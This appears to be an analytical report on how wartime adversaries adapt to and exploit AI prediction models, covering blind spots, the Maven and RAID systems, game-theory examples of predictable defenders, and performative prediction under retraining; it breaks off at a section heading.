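# How Adversaries Adapt to Exploit AI Prediction Models in War

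## What do military prediction models predict, and where do they fail?

A prediction model is a computer system that uses data to fill in missing information. In military use, that information may be what a shape in a drone picture is, where an enemy battalion is tonight, or what the battalion will do tomorrow. In statistics, "prediction" covers the present as well as the future, so software that labels a blur as a tank is predicting what a person standing next to the object would see. The predicting side is the one that runs the model, and the adversary is the one whose forces or actions the model predicts.

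Early systems ran on rules that experts wrote. Newer ones mostly use machine learning, in which software derives the rules from examples. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), both sides in Ukraine already use AI to process data and select targets, and Ukraine's deputy defence minister has said that AI goes through more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month.

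### Four prediction tasks

Military prediction models do four different jobs. The jobs differ in their inputs and outputs, and also in how often anyone finds out whether the prediction was right, a difference that gets less attention.

Object recognition models label and locate objects in pictures, video frames or radar returns. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, describes the Pentagon's Maven project as software that finds and identifies objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity. Feedback is plentiful by military standards, because an analyst can look at the same picture, correct the label and add the corrected picture to the training material. But an analyst fooled by a good decoy will confirm the mistake, and even a strike may not show whether the target was real. *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer,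 2015) reviews simulated battles that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran between 2004 and 2007, in which commanders found it hard to tell what state a target was in after they had fired at it.

Models that estimate location and movement predict where things are when no sensor can currently detect them. They combine scattered sightings, reports of incoming fire, terrain data and the positions of one's own troops into a map of probable enemy positions, now or some minutes ahead. The enemy's true positions seldom become known, which makes the map hard to check. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, wanted to test such a system on real operations but found very few with good enough records of where the enemy had actually been. Operators can correct the map when a unit opens fire from a wood, but not when it stays hidden and leaves at night.

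Anticipating enemy actions requires much more information. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, list the enemy's objectives, his view of his opponent's strengths and intentions, his doctrine, training and morale, the terrain and weather, ammunition and supplies, and the way each side's moves depend on the other's. The output is a sequence of likely actions, with times and places. The enemy always does something, so there is always an outcome to compare with the forecast, but by then the predicting side has usually acted on the forecast and may have changed that outcome. If a commander reroutes a convoy because software predicted an ambush, and no ambush takes place, it is hard to tell whether the software was wrong or the rerouting worked.

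Attack-warning models use similar data to decide whether to raise an alarm. In a 2020 article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Jacob Simpson described a hypothetical system of this kind. It would take counts of things like flights, ship movements and radar signals, group ordinary patterns of activity together, and flag anything that fell outside the groups. Simpson noted that nobody has data from wars that have not happened, so designers would have to simulate much of the training data from intelligence assessments of the enemy. Errors in those assessments would carry over into the model. Ten years of peace would also provide about 3,650 days of data without a single attack. A model that always predicted "no attack" would be right on every one of those days and still miss the first attack.

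Armies get less feedback on their models as the task shifts from recognition towards warning, so they are less likely to notice errors in time. An army can discover that its software mislabels a type of truck by reviewing a few hundred pictures, but it may not discover that its warning system misses a type of attack until it is attacked that way.

### Training and distribution shift

Suppose an army wants software that identifies enemy vehicles in drone pictures. Analysts label several thousand pictures by hand. Training then consists of adjusting the model's internal numbers, again and again, so that its average error on those pictures falls. In symbols, if $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the model with its adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $L$ a measure of how wrong an answer is, training searches for the $\theta$ that makes

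$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

as small as possible. Engineers next try the model on pictures that they kept out of the training. If it does well on those too, it generalises: it has picked up something more useful than a memory of the examples.

The held-back pictures usually come from the same drones, seasons and places as the training pictures, so a good result on that test shows only that the model will do well on similar pictures. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. Winter or a new camera can cause it. Chatham House lists it among the ordinary reasons a military AI system might malfunction.

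An invented example shows how an enemy can lower a model's accuracy without touching the model. Suppose the model is tested on 1,000 held-back pictures of vehicles, 20 of which show vehicles under camouflage nets. It gets those 20 wrong and the other 980 right, so its accuracy is 98 per cent. The enemy then puts nets over half of its vehicles. If the model still gets only the netted vehicles wrong, its accuracy drops to 50 per cent. In general, if $p$ is the share of vehicles under nets, the accuracy is $1-p$, so the enemy can lower it by covering more vehicles.

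The netted vehicles are a blind spot, a kind of input on which a model fails even though it performs well on average. A blind spot doesn't show in the average as long as the failing cases are rare.

### Where blind spots come from

The nets are an example of the simplest cause of failure, which is that the training data had too few such cases or none. Adding more pictures would fix this, provided someone realises which ones are missing.

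Misleading cues are harder to catch. If most of the pictures of missile launchers came from one test range with pale gravel, while the pictures of ordinary lorries came from roads, a model can learn to identify launchers by the gravel. Training favours any cue that lowers the average error, and the gravel does that as effectively as the outline of a launcher. Testing the model on held-back pictures doesn't reveal the problem, because they show the same range, and adding more pictures from the range strengthens the false connection. When the background changes, the model misses launchers on grass and mistakes lorries on gravel for launchers.

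Training data also lacks anything that did not exist when it was collected, such as a vehicle that entered service last month or a tactic that a brigade invented last week. Simulation can fill part of the gap, but only with things its designers could imagine.

Real failures can fit more than one category. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives the example of a system whose training rewards decisions that agree with existing doctrine. Agreement with doctrine is a reasonable proxy for sound judgement while the enemy fights conventionally, but it may not be against irregular tactics, which are hard to anticipate in training data. Such a failure would involve both a misleading cue and a missing case, as well as a novel situation if the tactics are new enough.

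These kinds of blind spots arise without anyone tampering with the model, because it learns from a finite set of past events. They differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker optimises to produce a wrong answer.

### The Maven Smart System

The most prominent current system is the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. This decision-support system combines data and model outputs into recommendations for commanders. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Google was the first technology partner and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then built a much wider platform. The journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a book on the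 project, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that every US combatant command now uses it.

Maven has spread quickly. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, as saying that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Mazol connected this growth with the war against Iran. In March, the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, had ordered that by the end of September Maven become a "program of record", a status that brings stable long-term funding. Palantir's Maven contract has a ceiling of $1.3 billion, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax.

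The system combines data from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and intelligence reports into one map. Palantir says in its demonstrations that there are more than 150 sources. Vision models mark potential targets on the map with yellow boxes, and friendly forces and no-strike zones with blue outlines. Another component proposes which weapon to use on each target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that since late 2024 the platform has also included Anthropic's Claude, a language model that commanders can use to list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the combined system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

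Officials thus mostly describe recognition and location, plus advice on what their own side should do. They mention forecasting the enemy's next move much less. However, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has said that Maven is expanding into modelling and simulation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

Little is publicly known about the models. Tom's Hardware writes that the vision models trained on millions of labelled images but gives no source for the number. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from providing services to the military, and Klare names OpenAI among the companies recruited to take over its role. Mazol has said that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data, and that secure computing power is one of its biggest constraints. An outsider cannot tell from this which vehicles, sensors and seasons the training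 images cover, how well the models cope with camouflage and decoys, or how often engineers retrain them. Anyone trying to guess the models' blind spots would need these facts, so the Pentagon has good reason to keep them secret, but without them nobody outside can check its claims.

Officials often cite Maven's speed. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then oversaw Maven, has said that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. One Army corps reportedly uses about 20 people to match the targeting output of a cell that had 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Maven's advocates also claim that it made targeting more accurate, but *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept, argues that there is no evidence for this. Accuracy matters more at such speed. If 2 per cent of recommendations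 were wrong, a system making 1,000 an hour would produce 20 wrong ones every hour.

### RAID, an early attempt to predict the enemy

Long before Maven, DARPA had tried the harder task of predicting what a thinking enemy would do. CADET, an earlier planning tool for the US Army, used a store of expert rules to look up a plausible enemy reaction to each friendly action, and then a counter to that reaction. If one unit was to pass through another's lines, for instance, the rules called for artillery fire from any enemy battery within range. Nine officers graded plans without knowing who or what had produced them. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 points out of 10, and those by human staffs averaged 4.4. Kott and Ownby concede that CADET's apparent ability to foresee the enemy several moves ahead was largely an illusion. It did not look ahead at all, and nothing in it dealt with deception.

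DARPA's RAID programme (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making, 2004 to 2008) set out to supply both. It focused on infantry fighting irregular forces in a city, a narrow and difficult setting. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two main parts. An adversarial reasoning module estimated each enemy team's mood and goals from its behaviour, then forecast where the teams would go by searching through moves and countermoves on both sides, much as a chess program does. A deception reasoning module looked for feints, decoys and hidden forces, partly by comparing what the enemy would give up to attempt a deception with what it would gain if the deception worked. Specialists built most of this by hand from models of terrain, weapons and tactics, with little learning from data, so RAID's blind spots would have come mainly from its designers' assumptions.

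In the first tests, in 2005, 18 American infantry teams with five armoured vehicles fought 20 insurgent teams in a simulated city. Five experienced wargamers commanded the insurgents. Each scenario ran twice with the same American commander, several days apart, once with a staff of four to advise him and once with RAID instead. Both sides could see every unit on the map. This was a large concession for a system meant to see through deception, because it left only feints to detect.

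RAID forecast enemy movement well. On average, the staff's predictions of enemy positions were off by about twice as much as RAID's. RAID also identified demoralised enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner than the staff. It spotted four of nine feints and the staff spotted three, a difference Ownby and Kott call insignificant. The evidence that RAID improved battle outcomes is weaker than their summary suggests. RAID's side scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, RAID's side averaged 75.5 against 72.3, a difference significant at 81 per cent, below the customary 95. Commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the scores reflect its advice as well as its forecasts.

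In later, more realistic experiments, each side started with information on only 20 to 25 per cent of the opposing force. To measure accuracy, Kott and Milks drew a circle around every estimated enemy position and enlarged the circles until they contained half of the actual positions. They took the radius of the circles as the error. The error was 76 metres or less for 60 per cent of RAID's estimates, and 115 metres or less for 60 per cent of the staff's. About 34 per cent of RAID's estimates came within 50 metres, against roughly 10 per cent of the staff's. This is the best evidence for RAID, but Kott and Milks acknowledge that the measure counts only the better-located half of the enemy. An estimate could still score excellently if the enemy hid half of its units perfectly and left the other half in plain view.

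Kott and colleagues attribute the experienced soldiers' worse performance mainly to fixed habits of thought. Staff members applied a pattern they had learned earlier and discounted evidence against it, so their estimates went badly wrong when the opponent kept innovating. This is a human version of distribution shift. On this account, RAID did better because it tracked every team and was not anchored to its first estimate. But a model that learns patterns from past battles can rely on them just as rigidly.

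These results come from the programme's own people. A more important limit for this report is that the enemy players had no opportunity to learn RAID's habits and play against them. They did not know whether they faced the staff or the software, and said in interviews afterwards that they could not tell. This made the comparison fair, but it meant that RAID was tested only against clever opponents who were not trying to beat it in particular. The Army went on to try RAID in exercises with real soldiers and vehicles, and Kott and Milks cite reports that the Army was adopting it.

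### A subject that wants the forecast to fail

Kott and Milks also wrote down, in one line, what sets military prediction apart. Let $S$ be the true state of the battlefield. The enemy's deception $D$ alters what there is to see, observers and sensors $R$ report some of it, and the software $F$ turns the reports into an estimate $S'$:

$$S' = F(R(D(S)))$$

Kott and Milks evaluated RAID by comparing it with human experts who had the same information. It would be desirable to certify that the gap between $S$ and $S'$ will probably stay below a tolerable limit, but they rejected that standard because the gap depends on $D$ and $R$ as much as on $F$, and a system that passes against one deceiver may fail against another. Comparing RAID with experts is a sensible way to choose between a machine and a staff, but it doesn't establish how far a commander can trust either of them against the next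 enemy.

Most uses of prediction involve no $D$. Storms and tumours, for example, do not adapt to mislead the models used to forecast or diagnose them. The closest civilian parallels are fraud detection and computer security, where people can profit from a model's errors. In war, the adversary's survival may depend on causing such errors, and the adversary controls much of the information the model receives. Kott and Ownby therefore listed among the open problems of pattern recognition the risk that an enemy might use the technique itself to deceive the side relying on it. By hiding some true information and displaying some that is false, the enemy can push the estimate towards a wrong conclusion. Kott and Milks point out that the enemy can partly predict what that conclusion will be.

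## Why would better prediction make an enemy change its behaviour?

An army loses little by driving past a camera if nobody has time to watch the video. Once software analyses all of it and passes the findings to the artillery, the army has a reason to travel at night, cover its vehicles or take another road. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), a Brookings Institution essay, gives a general argument for expecting such reactions. A longer version, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *International Security*.

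### Why cheap prediction creates new targets

The argument divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. In an artillery strike, a drone sends video (data), and a model labels a shape in it as a probable enemy gun (prediction). An officer decides whether destroying the gun justifies the shells and the danger to the farmhouse beside it (judgment), and the battery fires (action). Soldiers know roughly the same sequence as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgment" to mean deciding how much each possible outcome matters. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, their National Interest summary of the longer study, gives the example that a model can estimate how likely rain is, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet.

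Machine learning lets armies make predictions with less time and labour. This increases their demand for data and judgment, which they use with predictions, just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. An army whose analysts can watch only 100 hours of video a day has no use for 1,000 hours until software can go through them. Somebody must also decide what to do about each extra prediction, unless officers can specify the action in advance.

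Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that whatever makes an army strong also becomes an attractive target. This follows when one side's gain is the other's loss. An enemy gains nothing by spoiling drone pictures that nobody watches, but if good pictures let an army destroy ten more vehicles a week, spoiling them is worth up to ten vehicles a week to the enemy.

The enemy can also avoid competing where the software is good. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that if AI gets good at solving a problem, a savvy adversary will "attempt to change the problem". That means deliberately acting in ways the training data doesn't cover.

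Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that an enemy may invent tactics that are hard to detect, pursue aims nobody anticipated, spread disinformation, step up counterintelligence, or poison data by planting false or skewed examples in what a model learns from. All of these can make predictions wrong. They also expect enemies to present more controversial and morally fraught targets, contest the norms that make the use of force legitimate, and exploit divisions within alliances and societies. These responses can cause problems even when the prediction is correct. If a headquarters moves into an occupied block of flats, for example, a model may still find it, but the commander now has a much harder decision, which a more accurate model won't make easier.

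Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how clearly people can define what they want:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | Humans and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | Humans have the advantage (strategy, command) |

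An enemy can move a task from one cell to another, so the table is not a fixed list of jobs to automate. Recognising a common type of tank belongs in the top left as long as the tanks look as they did in the training pictures. New camouflage moves the task to the top right, where the goal is still clear but the relevant data are missing. Parking the tanks beside a hospital moves the task down a row, where the goal is less clear.

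The essay describes its strategic part as speculation. It shows that data and judgment become more rewarding to attack, but says little about how hard they are to attack. An army's training pictures, for example, may be very valuable but sit on a network that no enemy can reach. The argument therefore supports a claim about the enemy's incentives, but doesn't establish that an attack would succeed.

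Armed forces do seem to feel the incentive. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops are learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors and to feed poisoned data to an opponent. On the American side, *From Data to Victory*, by Grossman and the National Security Agency strategist Emily Goldman (2026), defines "analytic superiority" to include degrading the enemy's ability to collect data and build models. It also warns that an adversary can attack every step of the machine-learning process.

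The worry is also older than machine learning. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. As Lindsay recounts in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Parnas objected that programmers cannot write software that aims weapons without making assumptions about the enemy's weapons and targets, some of which the enemy may change on the day of battle. Parnas was thinking of hand-written rules, but a trained model also contains such assumptions, which come from its training data. Lindsay also cites Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell's list of conditions under which machine learning works well. One is that the thing to be learned should not change quickly. If AI speeds up war, as its advocates expect, that condition will be harder to meet.

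### A raider, a guard and two roads

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. It can show how an enemy's reaction ruins a good forecast. Suppose a raider chooses one of two roads each night and attacks supply traffic there. To the raider, a successful raid is worth 3 points on road A and 1 point on road B. The defender has one guard unit and must place it before knowing where the raider will go. If the raider meets the guard, the raider gets nothing.

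| Raider's gain | Guard on A | Guard on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Raider takes A** | 0 | 3 |
| **Raider takes B** | 1 | 0 |

The defender loses whatever the raider gains, so this is a zero-sum game. Cantwell (2003) recommends this type of game for comparing plans in a US Army monograph, *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*. *A Game Theory Model of Convoy Routing*, condensed from a 1953 paper for the US Navy Department, models a larger version in which one side distributes ships and escorts over several routes while the other distributes submarines.

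A best response is the action that serves one side best, given what the other side does. The raider's best response is B if the guard is on A, for a gain of 1, and A if the guard is on B, for a gain of 3.

The defender now has a prediction model trained on 100 nights when there was no guard. With none to avoid, the raider preferred A and used B only for a few nights in the middle, when A was flooded. The raider changed roads just twice, so the rule "same road as last night" would have been right on 97 of the last 99 nights, or 98 per cent.

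The defender starts to guard whichever road this rule predicts, and the raider works out what is going on. Last night's raid was on A, so the guard will be on A tonight. The raider takes B and gets 1. Tomorrow the guard will be on B, so the raider takes A and gets 3. From then on the guard alternates between the roads, always one night late, and the raider averages

$$\frac{1+3}{2} = 2.$$

The model's accuracy has fallen from 98 per cent to zero, although the model has not changed. A defender who had no model and left the guard on A would have lost only 1 a night. An enemy can exploit a defender who uses predictions in a predictable way, however well the model fitted the past.

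The defender can do better by choosing at random. Let $q$ be the share of nights on which the guard is on A. The defender rolls dice each evening, so the raider may know $q$ but never knows tonight's choice. A raid on A succeeds only when the guard is on B, which gives an average of $3(1-q)$. A raid on B succeeds only when the guard is on A, which gives an average of $q$. The raider will choose the road with the higher average, so the defender wants that higher number to be as low as possible. Raising $q$ makes A worse for the raider and B better, and the lowest point is where they are equal:

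$$3(1-q) = q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

If the defender guards road A on three nights in four, chosen at random, the raider averages 0.75 on either road and can't gain by favouring one. Any other share is worse for the defender. If the guard were on A half the time, the raider would take A and average 1.5. If it were there nine tenths of the time, the raider would take B and average 0.9. Choosing at random with fixed probabilities like this is called a mixed strategy.

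The raider has a mixed strategy too. If it takes A on a share $p$ of nights, it averages $1-p$ when the guard is on A and $3p$ when the guard is on B. These are equal at $p = \tfrac{1}{4}$, where both are again 0.75, so a careful raider uses the more valuable road only one night in four. An analyst could forecast "road B" every night and be right 75 per cent of the time, but this would not reduce the defender's losses. A guard who is always on B misses a quarter of the raids and loses 3 each time, an average of 0.75 a night, the same as with the dice. Once the raider notices that the guard never leaves B, it will take A every night and the loss will rise to 3.

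The same formulas show why better prediction in particular makes an enemy change. Suppose the raider usually takes road A, and a model sends the guard there on a share $q$ of nights. The raider does better by staying on A as long as $3(1-q)$ is larger than $q$, or $q$ is below three quarters. A model that gets the guard to A on half the nights halves the raider's gains there, but the raider still does better by staying. If the model gets the guard to A on nine nights in ten, the raider does better by switching to the other road. The threshold is higher if switching has drawbacks of its own.

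All this concerns forecasts based on habit. But when a drone sees the raider turn onto road A, the raider has already committed itself, and the raid fails if the guard can still get there in time. To counter this, the raider would have to deceive the defender, such as by sending an empty lorry down A first.

### Betting on what the enemy intends

Long before machine learning, American officers had a rule against relying on forecasts of an enemy's intentions. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) explains that US doctrine required commanders to choose the most promising course based on what the enemy was able to do, rather than what they expected him to do. Haywood called this doctrine conservative and used game theory to analyse the risk of departing from it.

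The road game lets us calculate that risk. Rolling dice limits the defender's average loss to 0.75 whatever the raider does. If the defender instead guards the road that the model predicts, it loses nothing when the raider sticks to its habit, but it loses the value of the other road when the raider reacts. Let $h$ be the chance that the raider sticks to its habit. If the model predicts A, the expected loss is $1-h$, so acting on the forecast is better than rolling dice when $h$ is above one quarter. If the model predicts B, the expected loss is $3(1-h)$, so $h$ has to be above three quarters. A commander therefore needs to know how accurate the model is, how much they would lose if the forecast is wrong, and how well the enemy can react.

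Haywood thought mixed strategies were harder to apply but might be useful for small military organisations. One likely reason is that a patrol leader picks a route every night, so the average result over many nights matters, whereas a general may decide on a particular landing only once. A general who left the more important target open because of a dice roll would also have trouble explaining the loss.

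The political scientist Alex Weisiger is more confident that armies end up mixing anyway. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he argues that adversaries in war quickly learn to avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose much of the time. The road game supports his claim within its limits, since no amount of computing power gets the defender below 0.75 against a raider who mixes correctly. But real commanders do not have a table of payoffs, and Cantwell says that solving such a game is easy compared with reducing a complex military situation to a few numbers.

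### How free is the enemy to change?

The raider in the game can change roads every night without penalty, and it understands the defender's model. Few real enemies have both advantages. Terrain, supplies, doctrine and habit all restrict what an army can do differently, and the army may not know that a model is predicting its behaviour. If these limits are tight enough, Goldfarb and Lindsay's savvy adversary may want to change the problem but be unable to. Lindsay concedes part of this in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, where he notes that geography, common infrastructure, shared practices and norms constrain combatants, more so in limited wars. He adds that military information systems work well on stable problems of this kind.

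The Battle of the Bismarck Sea in 1943 shows how much geography and weather can affect a battle. *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016) presents it as a game. A Japanese fleet had to sail from Rabaul to Lae, a three-day journey, by either a northern or a southern route. The Americans had enough aircraft to search both routes but could base their attack on only one, and moving the planes to the other would take a day. A storm would hide the fleet for the first day on the northern route, while the southern route would stay clear. If the Americans prepared for the northern route, they would get two days of bombing whichever way the fleet went. If they prepared for the southern route, they would get one day if the fleet went north and three if it went south.

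The northern route was therefore never worse for the Japanese and might be better. Game theorists call this dominance. It makes a player's choice predictable, but the player can't gain by defying the prediction. The Americans prepared for the north, the fleet came that way, and Allied aircraft sank all the transports and half of the escorts. Even if the Japanese commander had known exactly where the planes were, he could not have gained by going south. The raider in the road game could gain by switching, because leaving A was always better when the guard was there.

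Historical cases need some care, though, because a commander who seems to have reasoned cleverly about an enemy's options may have relied heavily on secret information about the enemy's plans. *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, a later note on Haywood's paper, reports that facts revealed long after the paper's publication change how we understand his historical case.

Supply needs limit an army's choices much as terrain does. A tank battalion needs fuel, ammunition and bridges that can carry its weight. Even if its commander knows that the enemy's software predicts he will take the main road, there may be no other road his fuel lorries can use. Light infantry has many more options.

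Doctrine and habit are weaker constraints. They persist because thousands of people have to act together and have all practised the same way of doing it. The experienced staff officers in the RAID experiments kept to familiar patterns even when their opponents kept innovating, and enemy officers would presumably do the same. Some armies meet a new weapon with old tactics. At Omdurman in 1898, a Sudanese army attacked a British-led force with machine guns and suffered terrible losses. Lindsay mentions the battle but treats such cases as outliers that armies have strong reasons not to repeat.

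A single order can also break a habit that has held for years. Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) points out that military intelligence predicts an enemy mainly from his doctrine and recent operations, and that neither reveals when he will do something unconventional. Brenner's *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) gives the example of Cuba in 1962, when the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over the island for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would be inclined to make the same mistake.

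Ignorance of the model protects the predicting side less than one might expect. Return to the two roads, with the guard following the "same road as last night" rule, and suppose that the raider has never heard of prediction models. It just changes roads after a failed raid and stays put after a successful one. Starting on A, it runs into the guard and gets 0. It switches to B and gets 1, stays on B and gets 0, then switches back to A and gets 3, after which the cycle repeats. The average is

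$$\frac{0+1+0+3}{4} = 1.$$

This is half of what the fully informed raider gets but still more than the 0.75 that a random guard would allow. An enemy can adapt to a model without knowing that it exists, provided that somebody survives the failures or hears about them. A raiding party that never returns cannot report whether it failed because of a prediction, a patrol or bad luck.

Of the four prediction tasks, these limits best protect estimates of location and movement, because terrain and supplies restrict movement directly. A convoy that was at a crossroads half an hour ago and drives at 40 kilometres an hour is within 20 kilometres of it, whatever its commander knows about the model. But physical limits only narrow the search. If there are two roads, the raider can still choose between them. The limits also help less with a unit that sits still under trees, or with soldiers who can walk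 anywhere.

Physics limits how far an enemy can fool object recognition, since a gun needs a barrel and a running engine gives off heat. But much of what a camera records is surface appearance, which an army can change with nets and paint in an afternoon. Attack warning is also hard to evade completely, because a large offensive needs troops and stockpiles near the front. The enemy can still present the build-up as an exercise, or attack in a way that needs no build-up. Predictions of the enemy's next action are the least protected, because they rely mainly on doctrine and habit, which the enemy can choose to abandon.

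Even the firmer constraints, those imposed by terrain and supplies, loosen over time. In a season, an army can buy lighter vehicles, retrain its officers and build several bridges, even though a battalion cannot build one overnight. Forecasts that rely on these constraints are therefore most reliable over hours or days. A model trained in spring on the routes of heavy columns may be of little use by autumn if the enemy has split its columns into small groups that travel across country.

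## Can retraining keep up with an enemy that reacts?

The usual remedy for an outdated model is retraining, which means fitting it again on newer data. If the enemy has split its columns into small groups, engineers add recent pictures of them to the training data and deploy the new version. Retraining works well when the change has nothing to do with the model, as with the first snow. It is less clear that retraining works when the enemy changed because of the model, since the enemy may change again in response to the new version.

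Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) gave this problem a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the prediction helps make itself true. Traffic forecasts can make themselves false, because drivers crowd onto the recommended road and jam it. Hardt (2026) calls such predictions self-negating in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. An enemy who evades a model also makes the model's predictions self-negating.

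### Data that depend on the model

Ordinary training treats the data as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data with a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which assigns to each setting $\theta$ of the model's adjustable numbers the data that will appear once that model is in use. For software that recognises vehicles, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ describes the vehicles that drones will photograph after the enemy has adapted. The performative risk is the model's average loss on these data:

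$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $Z$ is one example with its correct answer, $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is on it, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The setting $\theta$ appears twice because a new model changes both the answers and the data. Retraining takes only the answers into account. It collects data under the current model $\theta_t$ and finds the best model for them:

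$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

If this step returns the model already in use, that model is performatively stable. No other model would do better on the data that appear while it is deployed, so engineers have no reason to retrain. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, but it is not necessarily stable.

An invented example with a single number shows how retraining can succeed or fail. Suppose $\theta$ is the model's prediction of how many degrees warmer than its surroundings an enemy missile launcher will be in a thermal image. Launchers average 10 degrees when the enemy makes no effort to cool them. Once the model is in use, their average becomes

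$$10 + e\,\theta,$$

where $e$ measures the enemy's response. If $e$ is $-0.5$, the enemy cools its launchers by half a degree for every degree the model predicts. Each retraining sets $\theta$ to the latest average.

| Retraining | $\theta$ if $e=-0.5$ | $\theta$ if $e=-1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 6.25 | −4.88 |
| Later | settles near 6.67 | never settles |

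A negative value means the launchers are colder than the ground around them. With real launchers, the swings would stop growing at some physical limit.

The stable value solves $\theta = 10 + e\theta$, which gives $\theta = 10/(1-e)$. Each retraining multiplies the distance from this value by $e$. With $e=-0.5$ the distance halves every time. With $e=-1.2$ it grows by a fifth every time, even though a stable value still exists, at about 4.55. A model set to that value would fit the data, but repeated retraining from any other starting point moves the model further away from it.

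### When retraining settles

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues extends this to models with many numbers. It has three conditions:

- The enemy's sensitivity is at most $\varepsilon$. If two models differ by some distance, the data they lead to differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. The difference between two sets of data is the average distance by which one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other.
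- The loss is strongly convex with curvature at least $\gamma$. Plotted against the model's numbers, it forms a bowl that curves upwards everywhere, so there is one best model and a small push does not move it far.
- The loss is smooth, with constant $\beta$. Its slope changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the data or the model's numbers change.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. Two models a distance $r$ apart lead to data at most $\varepsilon r$ apart. This difference in the data changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon r$, which moves the minimum of the loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon r/\gamma$. Since $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each retraining brings any two starting models closer together. For the squared error in the launcher example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition is that the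 size of $e$ is below 1.

Engineers choose the loss, and with it $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but the enemy determines $\varepsilon$. Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle, though it sometimes does. In a simulation built on 18,357 credit records, the theorem covered only the weakest response they tried, but retraining also settled quickly for other weak responses. It failed to settle when the response was strong. The simulated applicants followed a formula, so the experiment is evidence about retraining rather than about how real people respond.

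Convergence may also take too long to be useful in a war. In the launcher example, the model's first error is 10 degrees. If $e=-0.5$, seven retrainings bring it below a tenth of a degree. If $e=-0.9$, which also satisfies the theorem, it takes 44. An army that retrained every week would need ten months, and the enemy would have to keep responding in exactly the same way throughout.

Abrupt responses break the sensitivity condition. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. A raider would produce this pattern by using a road whenever the model rates a raid there as less than 50 per cent likely and avoiding it otherwise. Retraining then produces the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 and is wrong every time, because each new model predicts the previous outcome. The predicting side does best by keeping its prediction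 at one half, which gives a squared error of 0.25 each time instead of 1.

### Strategic classification

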